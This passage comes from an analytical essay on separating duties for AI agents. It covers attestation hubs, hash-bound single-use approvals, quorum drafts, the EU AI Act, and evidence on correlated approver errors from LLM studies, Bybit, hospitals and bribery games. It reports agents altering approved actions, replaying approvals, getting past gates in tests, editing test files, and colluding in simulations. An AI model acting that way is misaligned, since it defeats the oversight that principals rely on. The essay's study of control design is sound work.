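| Quorum of 2 in 3 | Any two of three engineers | 3 |
| Attestation of three facts | Test server, code-review system, security scanner | 4 |

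These figures hold only if the gate works and nobody can deploy by another route. The figure of 4 also requires that different people control the three services. If one administrator can make all three report whatever she likes, the figure drops to 2, because she and the agent are enough.

### The agent as a courier

*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) develops independent attestation into a complete system, modeled on how institutions treat powerful professionals. Nobody supervises a doctor's reasoning, but a prescription for a controlled drug needs a verified patient record, a check for drug interactions and a valid registration, each from a different source. An AI agent likewise plans freely and its context stays in one piece, but it cannot carry out a gated action itself. Instead, it acts as a courier, collecting signed statements in four steps.

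1. The agent declares what it intends to do. A central program, the hub, answers with a random identifier for this one request and a list of the statements it needs.
2. The agent asks a separate service for each statement. Salfeld-Nebgen calls these services oracles. Each of them checks one fact and signs the result together with the identifier and an expiry time.
3. The agent submits the statements. The hub checks the signatures and applies a fixed rule to the facts. Unless the rule permits the action, the answer is no.
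4. If the answer is yes, the hub either performs the action itself or gives the agent a narrow token for it, and records the decision in a log.

The scheme depends on digital signatures. Each service signs its statements with a private key that it keeps secret, and the hub has the matching public key on file. The hub uses the public key to confirm that the service produced a statement and that nobody has changed it since. The agent can therefore deliver a service's statement but can't forge one. Each log entry includes a fingerprint of the entries before it, so if anyone alters an old entry, the later fingerprints no longer match.

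Salfeld-Nebgen's main example is the software company's problem, deploying to production. Three services have to supply statements: the test server, the code-review system and the security scanner. The hub then permits the deployment only if

- the tests passed, and they exercise at least 80% of the code;
- at least two reviewers approved the change, and no review comment is still open;
- the scanner found no vulnerability rated critical or high.

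In the sample statement, the test server reports that the tests passed with 94.2% coverage, and the statement expires at 12:05. Before it checks such facts, the hub rejects the request if any statement is missing, has expired, has an invalid signature or carries another request's identifier. If the only problem is that a reviewer left one comment open, the hub still refuses the request. An auditor with the log can repeat the whole calculation on the same facts and get the same result.

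A gate that checks only the agent's tool call could not do this. A command to deploy version 4.2 has the same name and parameters whether or not version 4.2 passed its tests. Salfeld-Nebgen argues for attestation on the grounds that whether many dangerous actions are correct depends on facts held in other systems, which sandboxes and monitors around the agent never check. Gates based on tool names and parameters are still useful for broader rules, such as which tools an agent may use and how often.

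The deployment rule also includes a dual authorisation, since it requires two reviewers. But the hub gets the number of approvals from the code-review system, not from the reviewers themselves, so whoever holds that system's signing key can report two approvals that nobody gave. The forger would still need genuine statements from the test server and the scanner. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that, in general, the hub can verify that a service signed a statement but not that the statement is true. The rule's protection therefore depends largely on whether the services are independent and who holds their keys, and in a small company the same infrastructure team might well run all three.

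A true statement can also be uninformative. "The tests passed" means little if the tests are poor, and the company's agent edits test files without asking anyone. Under the rule, only the two human reviewers could notice poor tests, and only if they read changes to the tests as carefully as changes to the product. The rule may also be badly chosen. If a company set the coverage threshold at 20%, the threshold would be enforced correctly but would still be too low.

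Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that the hub doesn't check whether a request serves what the principal wants, or whether a series of requests that are each proper could together cause harm. For example, a deployment can satisfy every condition and still go out an hour before the busiest sale of the year. Salfeld-Nebgen suggests adding human review for unusual requests, which brings back an approver who considers the act as a whole.

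A receipt for a completed action can serve as evidence for a later approval. In a second example, a medical agent wants to prescribe a controlled drug to a patient who has transferred from another clinic. Besides the licence and the interaction check, the rule requires proof that the patient's earlier records were released through the same system. The hub's signed receipt for that release is the proof. The software company could also use receipts to deal with untested backups. The hub would permit a deletion only with a receipt for a successful trial restore, which it could check automatically instead of having to judge whether the deletion is reversible.

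A working demonstration program exists, but Salfeld-Nebgen did not measure how many bad actions the scheme stops or how much delay it adds. New gated actions are easy to add because the agent reads each action's requirements when it needs them, so nobody has to rebuild the agent. Each gated action still requires collecting several statements, however. Salfeld-Nebgen considers that overhead proportionate for high-stakes actions and possibly excessive for routine ones, which is a reason to limit the mechanism to a short list of actions.

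### One action, for a short time, once

Signatures and multiple approvers are of little use if the agent can apply an approval to a different action. In a hypothetical case from Tsipursky's *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, a purchasing employee approves a machinery order after seeing the supplier, quantity and maximum price. Two minutes later, the agent finds a revised spreadsheet, increases the quantity and changes the delivery address. Nobody approved the changed order, although the employee did approve the original and the agent may not have meant any harm.

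An approval should apply only to the exact action the approvers reviewed. To enforce this, the software computes a hash of the request, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one character of the request. Each approver signs the hash, and just before execution the system computes it again from what is about to run. If the two hashes differ, the approval doesn't apply and the agent has to ask again.

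The fingerprint has to come from the final version of the action. A user's request becomes a goal, the goal becomes a plan, and the plan becomes a tool call with an amount and a recipient, and each of these can differ from the one before. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, therefore let a system judge an action only once every relevant parameter is filled in. Approving the plan "pay the hosting bill" doesn't release any money, because the approval has to cover a specific sum and a specific account. Approvers have to act more often, since they can't sign off a whole project at the start, but they see what will actually happen.

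Salfeld-Nebgen's deployment example is less strict than this. The sample statement from the test server includes the request's identifier, the result and the coverage, but no fingerprint of the tested code. The identifier prevents the agent from using the statement for a different request, but does not by itself establish that the version going live is the one that passed. To check this, the company would have to put the build's fingerprint into the declaration or into every statement, and have the hub compare them.

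A fingerprint also doesn't help if approvers don't know what they are signing, because the cryptography would prove they approved an action even if they never saw its details. Tsipursky recommends replacing a button that reads "Continue with agent action" with a screen that shows the recipient, the exact change, the records it affects and the money at stake, with a visible way to refuse.

Approvals have to expire because conditions can change after a check. Somebody may discover a new vulnerability in the code an hour after the scan, or a regulator may revoke a licence. Salfeld-Nebgen points out that an expiry time limits the gap between the check and the action but doesn't close it. For facts that can change abruptly, the expiry period has to be very short, or the hub has to check again immediately before it acts. A scanner can repeat its work in minutes, but two engineers may need an afternoon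 to read a large change, so it makes sense to give the engineers' approval a longer expiry period and have the agent collect the automated statements last.

Finally, an approval has to stop working after one use. If the company's approvers agree to one $500 refund and the approval stays valid until the evening, an agent stuck in a loop could pay the refund forty times. Each payment would match the approved fingerprint and fall within the permitted period, so only a record that the approval has been used would prevent the second payment.

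Keeping that record correctly is difficult because two copies of a program may present the same approval at the same instant and both find it unused. Wu and colleagues, who work for a security company, separate the decision that an action is permissible from the grant that lets it run. A grant starts as issued and ends as consumed, expired or revoked, and it can't leave any of these final states. They tested this on a small program for financial transfers by having 32 processes try to use the same grant simultaneously. In each of 100 trials, exactly one succeeded. The test shows that the rule can work when a program keeps its records in one machine's memory, but not that it would hold across a bank's many servers.

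Wu and colleagues also distinguish between evidence that is unknown, missing, expired or in conflict with other evidence. Each is a different fault for an engineer to repair, but none counts towards approval. They separate the organisation's basic policy from department rules, which may add requirements but may not remove or reinterpret any in the basic policy. This prevents a team under pressure from quietly dropping the second approver.

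*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* measures the effects of binding and single use. Its only author, an independent researcher, built a gate and tested it on 31 cases in which the approved action had changed or the approval was invalid. Checking the content immediately before execution raised the number of cases the gate stopped from 19 to 28. One version of the gate also accepted used approvals and blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse one. When each approval was limited to one use, the gate blocked all such attempts. The researcher had not fully planned either safeguard from the start, and added them because tests exposed the gaps.

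### A draft protocol for quorums

*Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)* (Schrock, 2026) sets out the checks for a quorum of people in enough detail to program. It is an internet draft, not a standard. Internet drafts are working documents that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. Schrock submitted this one as an individual and works for a company that develops the underlying protocol. The current version, the fifth, will lapse on 10 March 2027 unless Schrock renews it.

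An organisation using EP-QUORUM writes a policy that lists the eligible approvers and their roles, and sets the number who must approve and the time limit. In the draft's example, a programme officer, an authorising official and an inspector general must all sign, in that order. By default, every later signature must come within 900 seconds of the first. Each approver signs on their own device, and each signature covers the hash of the same action.

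The system then checks that enough people on the list have validly signed this action within the time limit. The approvers must differ from one another and from whoever started the request. Their keys must also differ, because otherwise one person enrolled under two names could sign twice with the same device. If any check fails, or the software meets a condition it doesn't recognise, the system treats the quorum as not met. Two of three required signatures give no partial authority.

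One program collects the signatures as they arrive and can reject an unsuitable one immediately. The program that carries out the action repeats every check itself. The same precaution makes sense for the software company. If the agent's own software collects the approvals, the deployment server should verify them independently rather than accept a message that they are valid.

When order matters, each later approver can sign a fingerprint of the previous approver's completed signature. The inspector general's signature then depends on the other two having signed first. Schrock acknowledges that the method in earlier versions of the draft did not establish this order, despite claims that it did, and that the replacement has no formal proof yet. Even if the new method works, it shows only that one signature depends on another. It can't show whether the inspector general read what the others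 had approved, or when anyone signed, because the times are whatever the signing software records.

An approver can also refuse, and the refusal is a signed record like an approval. Once an approver has denied a request, that authorisation can never become an approval. If an action needs two approvals out of three, and two people approve but the third refuses, Schrock leaves it to the organisation to decide how much the refusal should count. A company using confined splitting would do well to let any refusal at least pause the action, because the person who objects may have noticed a problem the others missed.

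Schrock's draft forbids anyone to claim that a quorum is proof against collusion. Extra signers may even weaken review if each assumes that the others have read the request. Schrock therefore restricts quorums to "genuinely high-consequence, low-frequency actions", the same restriction as in confined splitting. Organisations should also record how long each approver looked at the request. A signature three seconds after the page opened is evidence of rubber-stamping, though organisations will usually notice it only after the action has run.

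The draft counts only approvals from people, so the arrangement from the start, an engineer and a separately built AI reviewer, would supply just one of the two it requires. In Salfeld-Nebgen's scheme, most of the parties are machines. The two designs reflect a disagreement about what a second approver is for. Only a person can be answerable for the decision, but a good automated checker may be more useful than a tired engineer for catching a faulty deployment at three in the morning.

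### Two people in the EU AI Act

European law requires two approvals in only one place, and there both must come from people. The rule is Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act, which covers remote biometric identification and appears in its current wording on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 17* reproduces the definition of such a system, which identifies people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. Nobody using the system may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

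Suppose a stadium lawfully uses cameras to look for banned fans, and the system matches a man at the gate. Under the EU AI Act, two trained employees must each compare the images before the guards turn him away. This is dual authorisation, since both employees check the same thing. The law requires little independence between them. According to the Act's explanatory text, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they may belong to the same organisation, and one may be the person operating the system.

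The rule has a broad exception for systems used in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers the rule disproportionate. In those areas someone may lose their liberty or their right to stay because of a false match, so the second check may be missing where an error does most harm. But a border post that checks thousands of travellers an hour could not easily find two trained people for every match.

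The requirement doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets 2 December 2027 as the start date for this class of high-risk system, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same date. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. So there is no experience yet of how organisations will carry out the double check or how often the second person will disagree with the first.

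Article 14(5) is a precedent for confined splitting because it requires two people for only one consequential kind of decision. It does not regulate agents in general, so it does not require a second human approver before an agent deletes a company's database. The rest of Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee every high-risk system, override its output and stop it, but does not specify how many people.

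### A test with 313 cases

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, a preprint of September 2026, is the most direct attempt to measure how much enforcement achieves. The researcher first tested the easiest alternative to enforcement, an instruction to seek explicit approval before any dangerous action. Three models from different developers (Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra) received the same instruction, and each judged 150 cases five times.

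The models permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations. That figure probably overstates how permissive they were, because the paper's main results assume the agent will answer its own requests for confirmation and therefore count those requests as permission. The models were also inconsistent. Depending on the model, all five answers to the same case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time, even with the randomness setting at zero. The same instruction may work one day and fail the next, so a company can't rely on it as an approval gate.

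The system under test instead divides the work among four roles outside the model. A planner drafts an action, a policy gate checks it, an executor runs only what the gate has let through, and an auditor reviews the records. The gate can allow an action, deny it or send it to a human. If the human doesn't answer in time, that counts as a refusal. The evaluation ran eight versions of the system, from no protection to the full design, on 313 cases. Of these, 54 were ordinary work and the rest were dangerous operations, attempts to get past the gate and deliberate faults. The table shows four of the versions, with success rates for 117 attempts to get a forbidden operation past the gate.

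| Version | Attempts that succeeded (of 117) | Ordinary tasks denied (of 54) |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 115 (98.3%) | 0 |
| Gate with simple text rules | 51 (43.6%) | 0 |
| All roles and checks | 36 (30.8%) | 0 |
| The same, inside a sandbox | 9 (7.7%) | 6 (11.1%) |

The share of attempts that succeeded fell from 98.3% to 7.7%, but the last part of that drop, from 30.8%, came from the operating system's sandbox rather than the division of roles. The sandbox limits which files a program can touch, regardless of who approved what. Splitting authority only for irreversible and high-stakes actions therefore also requires ordinary access limits. A company that installed the approval scheme but left the agent's machine unrestricted would be relying on a check that let through almost a third of these attempts.

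The 7.7% figure is also less certain than it looks, because it comes from a model of how the sandbox behaves, not from running every case. When the researcher ran the 66 suitable cases for real, 5 of them (7.6%) had an effect. These were not the cases the model had predicted, so the agreement between the two figures is partly luck. The sandbox's own effect is better established. In a direct comparison of 88 cases with the sandbox on and off, 45 went through only when it was off, and none went through only when it was on.

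The controls caused six of the 54 ordinary tasks (11.1%) to fail. With so few tasks, the true rate could plausibly lie between about 5% and 22%. The gate had approved all six failed tasks, but the sandbox blocked folders that the gate treated as permitted. Better configuration might prevent most of these failures. The test did not measure the hours that approvers spend reading requests, which are a separate burden.

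Running the system also exposed four programming errors that nobody had found by reviewing the design. One made the system refuse requests because part of the program was broken, but in the totals the system just looked strict. Another made 31.32% of the log records disappear without warning when eight processes wrote to the log at once. A repair eliminated the loss but made writing each entry about four and a half times slower. Tamper-evident logs like those Salfeld-Nebgen relies on protect existing entries, but a company has to test separately whether every decision is logged.

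This test is limited evidence on premise 2. The gate was tested by one person, on one computer with one operating system, and the paper doesn't consider collusion between agents. More fundamentally, the main results treat every request for human approval as granted, so they don't test an approver's judgement. The 7.7% is what gets past fixed rules and a sandbox under that assumption, and a person who refused some of the bad requests would lower it. The assumption also makes the other column look better than it should, because an ordinary task that would have waited for a human counts as finished. The test gives a rough idea of how well software can hold an agent to a decision, but it doesn't estimate the term a from the earlier sum, which is the share of dangerous requests that two approvers would let through.

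## When a second approver adds protection

Even if the software enforces every approval, premise 2 still depends on how often both approvers accept a request they should have refused. That share, *a* in the earlier sum, depends heavily on whether they make their mistakes on the same requests.

### The arithmetic of shared mistakes

Suppose each of two approvers misses a bad action with probability p, and let r be the correlation between their misses. If r = 0, a miss by one approver makes a miss by the other no more likely. If r = 1, they always miss the same actions. Both miss a bad action with probability

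p² + r · p(1 − p)

The term p² is the chance that both approvers miss the same action if their misses are independent, and the other term is the increase due to correlation. The table uses p = 0.10. Its last column puts the result into the earlier sum, assuming the gate misses a tenth of D (the harm from single dangerous actions). That column leaves out harm from ungated steps.

| r | Both miss | Share of one approver's misses that the other catches | Share of D that remains |
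|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% | 10.9% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% | about 15% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 19% |

Dividing the formula by p gives p + r(1 − p), the share of one approver's misses that the other also misses. This share is never smaller than r, so with r = 0.5, a second approver can at most halve the misses, however careful both are.

A third approver may add very little. In one simple model, all approvers decide as if they were one person in a fraction r of cases and decide independently in the rest. The probability that k approvers all miss is r · p + (1 − r) · p^k, which for k = 2 is the formula above. With p = 0.10 and r = 0.5, adding a third approver lowers this probability from 5.5% to 5.05%, and adding more cannot bring it below 5%.

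Two approvers can have a high r without communicating, because some bad requests are harder to spot than others. Suppose 90% of bad requests are crude and each approver misses 2% of them, while the other 10% are subtle and each approver misses 82%. Each approver then misses 10% of bad requests overall, but 6.8% of bad requests get past both, most of them subtle, which corresponds to an r of about 0.64.

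Independent approvers also block more harmless requests, since either one can stop a request. If each wrongly refuses 5% of harmless requests, together they stop 9.75% when their errors are unrelated, but only 5% when their errors coincide.

Approvers can lose their independence if they share weaknesses, rely on the same misleading information, leave the work to each other, or collude. The evidence on these problems comes from quite different fields, and very little of it concerns AI agents.

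### Models with the same weaknesses

The easiest way to add a second AI approver is to run another copy of the first with a different prompt. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that this helps little, at least for writing code, where changing a model's prompt or randomness setting did not make its output more varied.

In their own work, Kim and colleagues compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford University, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average on Helm, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. One model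 from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Choosing models with different brand names therefore doesn't guarantee that the models are different.

These percentages measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, while r depends on how often both are wrong about the same question. Approvers only answer yes or no, so two who both accept a bad request always give the same wrong answer. The figures show that the models have more in common than their different names suggest, but 60% can't be used as a value of r in the formula.

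The same data give some idea of which pairs of models are more likely to make the same errors. On Helm, two models from the same company agreed on their errors 2.2 percentage points more often than two from different companies. Accuracy mattered more, with agreement about 13.5 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a company added 6.6 points and sharing a base architecture added 7.6, while the same increase in accuracy added about 5. Kim and colleagues report that concurrent work by Goel and colleagues, using another measure of similarity, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, so if the pattern has continued, the errors of two of today's best models may overlap more.

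In another experiment, closer to what an approver does, Kim and colleagues had one model judge other models' answers by comparing them with its own. The judge gave less accurate models too much credit, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. In several cases the effect was especially large for models from the judge's own company. So overlap between an approver and the agent matters, as well as overlap between approvers. If the software company's agent and its AI reviewer misread what a retention setting does in the same way, the reviewer will find nothing wrong with the change.

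### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves stole $1.46 billion in Ethereum from Bybit, a Dubai cryptocurrency exchange, according to *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* in Communications of the ACM. Bybit kept the money in a multi-signature wallet, which releases funds only after several people approve the transaction. This split approval for an irreversible, high-impact action, as confined splitting recommends, but it didn't prevent the theft because the approvers signed.

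The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* explains that attackers had altered the wallet provider's web page to show Bybit's signers the intended destination while the money went elsewhere. The signers thought they were approving a routine transfer. The Safe Ecosystem Foundation published the wallet team's preliminary finding that the attack had come through one developer's compromised computer. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said all the signers had seen the same false display with the correct address, according to Blockworks' *$1.4B Bybit hack raises questions over Safe’s transaction security*.

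Each signer could have read the screen carefully and still approved the theft, so they were certain to make the same mistake. More signers looking at the same page would probably have approved it too. Binding the signatures to an exact action didn't help either, because the signers didn't know what that action was. A signer who had decoded the transaction with separately maintained software might have seen the real destination.

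The attackers were outsiders, and these accounts contain no evidence that an AI agent took part. But an agent that writes the summary both approvers rely on is in much the same position as that web page, and even an honest mistake in the summary would mislead them both.

### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals have used second approvers for decades. Before one nurse gives a patient a medicine, another verifies the drug, the dose and other details. The check is independent if the second nurse works these out without hearing the first nurse's answers, and primed if the first nurse shares some of them, such as the dose.

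In 2016, observers at a Sydney children's hospital followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required double-checks for 3,563 of these doses and gave step-by-step instructions for keeping the checks independent. Only 36 of those doses (1%) got an independent check, while 3,296 (92.5%) got a primed one and 231 got an incomplete check or none. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked found 72 errors per 100 double-checked doses and 71 per 100 others, counting departures from the hospital's rules for preparing medicines as errors. After adjusting for differences between nurses, patients and wards, the odds of an error with a double-check were 0.89 times those without (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21), so a modest benefit remains possible. These results are evidence about primed checks, because there were too few independent checks to estimate their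 effect.

For the remaining 1,577 doses, nurses could decide whether to ask for a second check. They did so for 416 doses, which had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 per 100 for the rest. The check may not have caused the difference, since nurses chose when to ask. Still, the result is mildly encouraging for confined splitting, which also uses a second approver only for some actions.

A small randomised simulation gives more direct evidence that a second person can help. Of 21 pairs of nurses told to double-check, seven found the errors that the experimenters had planted, compared with two of 22 pairs in the single-check group. Still, two-thirds of the double-checking pairs missed the errors. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 ordering and preparation errors that nurses could still have caught at the double-check, but they caught none. In 14 cases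 the nurses went over the incorrect step together and neither identified it as wrong.

The wider literature is no more conclusive. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review that found too little evidence to say that double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking, partly because most comparative studies had not established whether the checks were independent. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, another review, notes that a record of a completed check doesn't show that the check was independent.

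*Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units that care for newborn babies, is weak evidence against checking only dangerous actions. Units that double-checked the preparation of only high-alert drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors as units that double-checked every drug. But units with no double-check did not differ clearly from those that checked everything, which would be odd if checking explained the result. The units reported their own errors, and the comparison did not adjust for other differences between them. Units that checked only high-alert drugs may have introduced those checks because they had already had many errors, or they may report errors more thoroughly.

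### Guards who rely on each other

Approvers may also rely on each other to do the reading, as Schrock warned. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation, participants completed a median of one of the seven items in a double-check. They checked the dose most often, but only 48% of the time. The result shows that people may skip most of a formal check, but not whether they do so because they trust a colleague.

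In a 2004 article on guards at nuclear sites, Scott Sagan argued that adding guards to improve security can increase the risks they are meant to reduce. He called this the *Problem of Redundancy Problem*. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) lists his three reasons: one fault may defeat all the guards together (common-mode error), guards may leave the work to each other (social shirking), and people may take greater risks because they feel protected (overcompensation). Ghaffarzadegan's computer simulation supported the first two. Common-mode errors could make extra guards counterproductive, and shirking made that worse.

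The harm from shirking depends on how quickly each guard's attention falls as guards are added. If each of n guards independently stops an attack with probability e, the probability that at least one stops it is 1 − (1 − e)^n. In Sagan's numerical example, e is 75% for a lone guard and falls by 15 percentage points for every guard with each addition. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, instead assumed that each addition reduces every guard's effectiveness by a fixed share of its current value, either 15% or 5%. The table shows the chance of stopping the attack under each assumption.

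| Guards | Minus 15 points each | Times 0.85 each | Times 0.95 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

A second guard helps under all three assumptions, which differ only on the effect of adding more. Bunn considers multiplication more plausible, because many sites employ large guard forces and evidently don't believe that doing so makes each guard useless. But he found no public data on how strong the effects are.

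Two approvers can do worse than one if each relies on the other to catch bad requests. Suppose one approver working alone misses 10% of bad requests. If the two approvers' errors are unrelated, the pair does worse than that only when each misses more than about 32%, the square root of 0.10. If their errors are correlated at r = 0.5, the pair does worse once each misses more than about 17%. Shirking is therefore much more dangerous when the approvers have the same weaknesses or read the same summary.

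### Bribing two officials

Anti-corruption advisers often recommend the four-eyes principle, which requires at least two people to conduct a piece of business. Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested it in a bribery game with 192 participants. In each round, a player acting as a client could send an official up to 12 units of money, which the experiment tripled. The official could reject the bribe, or accept it and decide whether to do the client a favour. The favour earned the client 16 units, cost the official 4 and took 24 from the public, represented by other participants or a donation to Doctors without Borders. Participants kept the same partners for ten rounds.

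Some groups had one official and others had two who decided together. If the two disagreed twice, they could exchange messages for a minute, and if they still disagreed, the honest choice won, so either official could block a corrupt deal. With one official, 25% of possible corrupt deals succeeded. With two, 47% succeeded when each official received the full bribe, and 42% when they had to share it. If the two officials had each gone along a quarter of the time, independently, about 6% would have succeeded.

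The correlation formula cannot produce this result. Even with r = 1, two officials who each go along 25% of the time would do so together in only 25% of cases. Deciding jointly must have made the individual officials more willing, or drawn larger bribes, or both. Bribes to pairs were somewhat larger, but pairs were also more likely than single officials to deliver the favour for large bribes of the same size. Schikora interpreted the messages as showing that arguments about profit crowded out concern for the public.

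In *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment*, Frank, Li and colleagues (2015) compared groups with individuals in China and Germany. They found more corruption in groups, both among those offering bribes and among those taking them, except among German women. When other experimenters required two people to decide on the briber's side, the rule had no effect in a single round but reduced bribes over repeated rounds.

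All these games leave out much of a real workplace. In Schikora's game, no one investigated or dismissed corrupt officials, and participants earned about €14 on average. An engineer whose signature stays in a log has more to lose. The results are still a reason to have each approver record a decision before they can negotiate, and to vary who works with whom, although Schikora tested neither measure.

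For AI approvers, the evidence is more indirect. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue that agents which behave acceptably alone can drift into collusion when they interact repeatedly. They cite market simulations in which language-model agents divided up products or reduced competition without being told to. An Australian government framework published in August 2026, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, also examines coordination that evades monitoring as a possible failure. Selling products is a different task from approving deployments, though, and developers can design an approver to have no stake in whether the agent finishes its work. But two AI approvers that were built from one model and shared a communication channel would meet several of the conditions that Drexler said make collusion easier.

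### What an approver should see

Confined splitting keeps the whole context with one agent, so its approvers face a dilemma. Suppose the software company's agent asks to delete 40,000 customer records. An approver who sees only the command can't tell whether these are duplicates or the only copies. If the agent supplies a full account, including the customer's complaint, the search for duplicates and the reasons for deleting them, the approver can follow the argument but may accept a false step in it. If 5% of bad requests look harmless in the agent's account, adding more approvers who rely only on that account can't bring the share they miss below 5%.

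Most directly, approvers can gather evidence themselves. An engineer could query the database for the 40,000 records before reading the agent's explanation. This addresses the fault in the Bybit case. The Sydney hospital's policy required the same kind of independent check, but with only a policy in place, staff did so for just 1% of doses. Software can enforce it better, for example by hiding the agent's account and the other approver's verdict until the approver has recorded an initial finding. The evidence must also come from somewhere the agent can't write to. If the agent marked the duplicates itself, a query for records with that mark only repeats the agent's judgement. Attestation by separate sources automates part of this work, but a person still has to decide which facts matter.

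The two approvers can also review different information. One might read the agent's full account and judge whether the deletion serves its purpose, while the other sees only the exact command and the affected records. A misleading account would then affect only the first approver's judgment. This adds protection, but without the account, the second approver will question more legitimate deletions.

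Choosing models from different families mainly addresses shared weaknesses, and the Helm results suggest that a change of supplier alone may not achieve much. How different the models' errors are can matter more than how good the second model is. If two approvers miss bad requests with different probabilities p₁ and p₂, both miss with probability

p₁p₂ + r · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

A company that picks the two models with the highest scores may not get the safest pair. As an invented example, suppose two strong models each miss 10% of cases and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Both miss the same 5.5% of cases. If one is replaced by a weaker model that misses 20%, but whose errors have a correlation of only 0.1 with the other's, both miss the same 3.2%.

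A person and a model are likely to differ more in their judgements than two models are. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and compared the ratings with their own. Two models' departures from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65, so the models tended to differ from the people in the same direction. Such ratings are subjective, and the people may sometimes have been wrong, but the result suggests that a person adds a judgement that a second model would not. This advantage shrinks if the person reads the model's verdict first, as when a nurse hears the dose before checking it. The person may also come to rely on the model and stop reading the requests, or tire after too many of them.

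The remaining proposal is to let approvers refuse without giving a reason, which suits an approver who sees little. If a refusal required a proven fault, the agent, which knows far more about the task, would usually win the argument, and an uneasy approver would have to sign. Under this proposal, doubt is enough to refuse. The drawback is that neither the agent nor the company learns what was wrong from an unexplained refusal, so it makes sense to invite a reason afterwards without making the refusal depend on it. The refusal must also cover later requests for the same thing. Two approvers who let through 1% of bad requests would let through almost 10% if the agent could submit each one ten times and they judged it afresh each time. But Schikora's officials could already veto without justification, and pairs still allowed more corruption than single officials. The right to refuse adds protection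 only if at least one approver notices the problem and wants to stop it.

### Testing the approvers

None of these experiments had approvers judge an AI agent's actions, so they can't supply the value of r for confined splitting. They do show that two signatures can provide anything from most of the expected protection to none, so a company has to test its own approvers. Bunn recommends measuring guard forces in mock attacks instead of arguing from theory, and approvers are easier to test. A company could mix 200 known-bad requests in with ordinary ones, block the bad ones from running, and record each approver's answers separately. If the engineer and the AI reviewer each miss 20 bad requests, including 11 that both miss, then p is 0.10, the pair misses 5.5% and r is 0.5.

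Even 200 requests give only a rough estimate, since the true rate at which both approvers miss a mistake could plausibly be from about 3% to 10%. The test requests have to include subtle mistakes, because both approvers may catch every crude one and still overlook the same subtle ones. They also have to be unannounced. Guards at American nuclear plants know when a mock attack is under way, and Bunn points out that these artificial conditions probably reduce shirking.

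## How much of the safety tax confined splitting removes

Approvers need time to review actions carefully, but according to premise 3, dangerous actions are rare enough that these reviews cause little delay. Confined splitting reduces the safety tax by the difference between what a principal would lose by dividing the whole job among several agents and what it still loses at the gate. Researchers have measured the first loss only indirectly. The second depends on how rare dangerous actions are and how many harmless ones the gate stops by mistake.

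### The price of dividing the whole job

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of single agents with teams. Its current version covers 260 configurations, each a combination of a model, a set of tasks and a way of organising agents. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic worked on six sets of tasks, either alone or in one of four kinds of team. Single agents and teams had the same tools and instructions, and about the same computing budget.

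Teams did best on a set of financial analysis tasks. One agent read regulatory news, another read company filings, a third looked at operations, and a coordinator combined their findings. This raised the average score from 0.349 to 0.631, a gain of 80.8%. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team gave each of these steps to a different agent and spent much of its budget on messages. Teams also scored 2% to 15% lower on software repairs.

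The average change across all the tasks was a loss of 0.3%, but this combines very large gains with very large losses. Teams also needed 58% to 515% more rounds of reasoning. A single agent averaged 7.2 rounds per task, while the four kinds of team averaged between 11.4 and 44.3.

These figures only approximate the safety tax of full fragmentation, because the researchers divided the work to improve performance, not safety, and their design did not make dangerous outcomes depend on two agents' consent. The tax could be higher than the figures suggest, because full fragmentation would also divide the planning tasks, which a principal seeking performance can leave to one agent, and would withhold information that members of an ordinary team could share. It could also be lower with newer models, since the most recent ones in the study were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two of the six task sets,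 including the software repairs, had only 20 tasks per configuration, so their smaller differences are uncertain.
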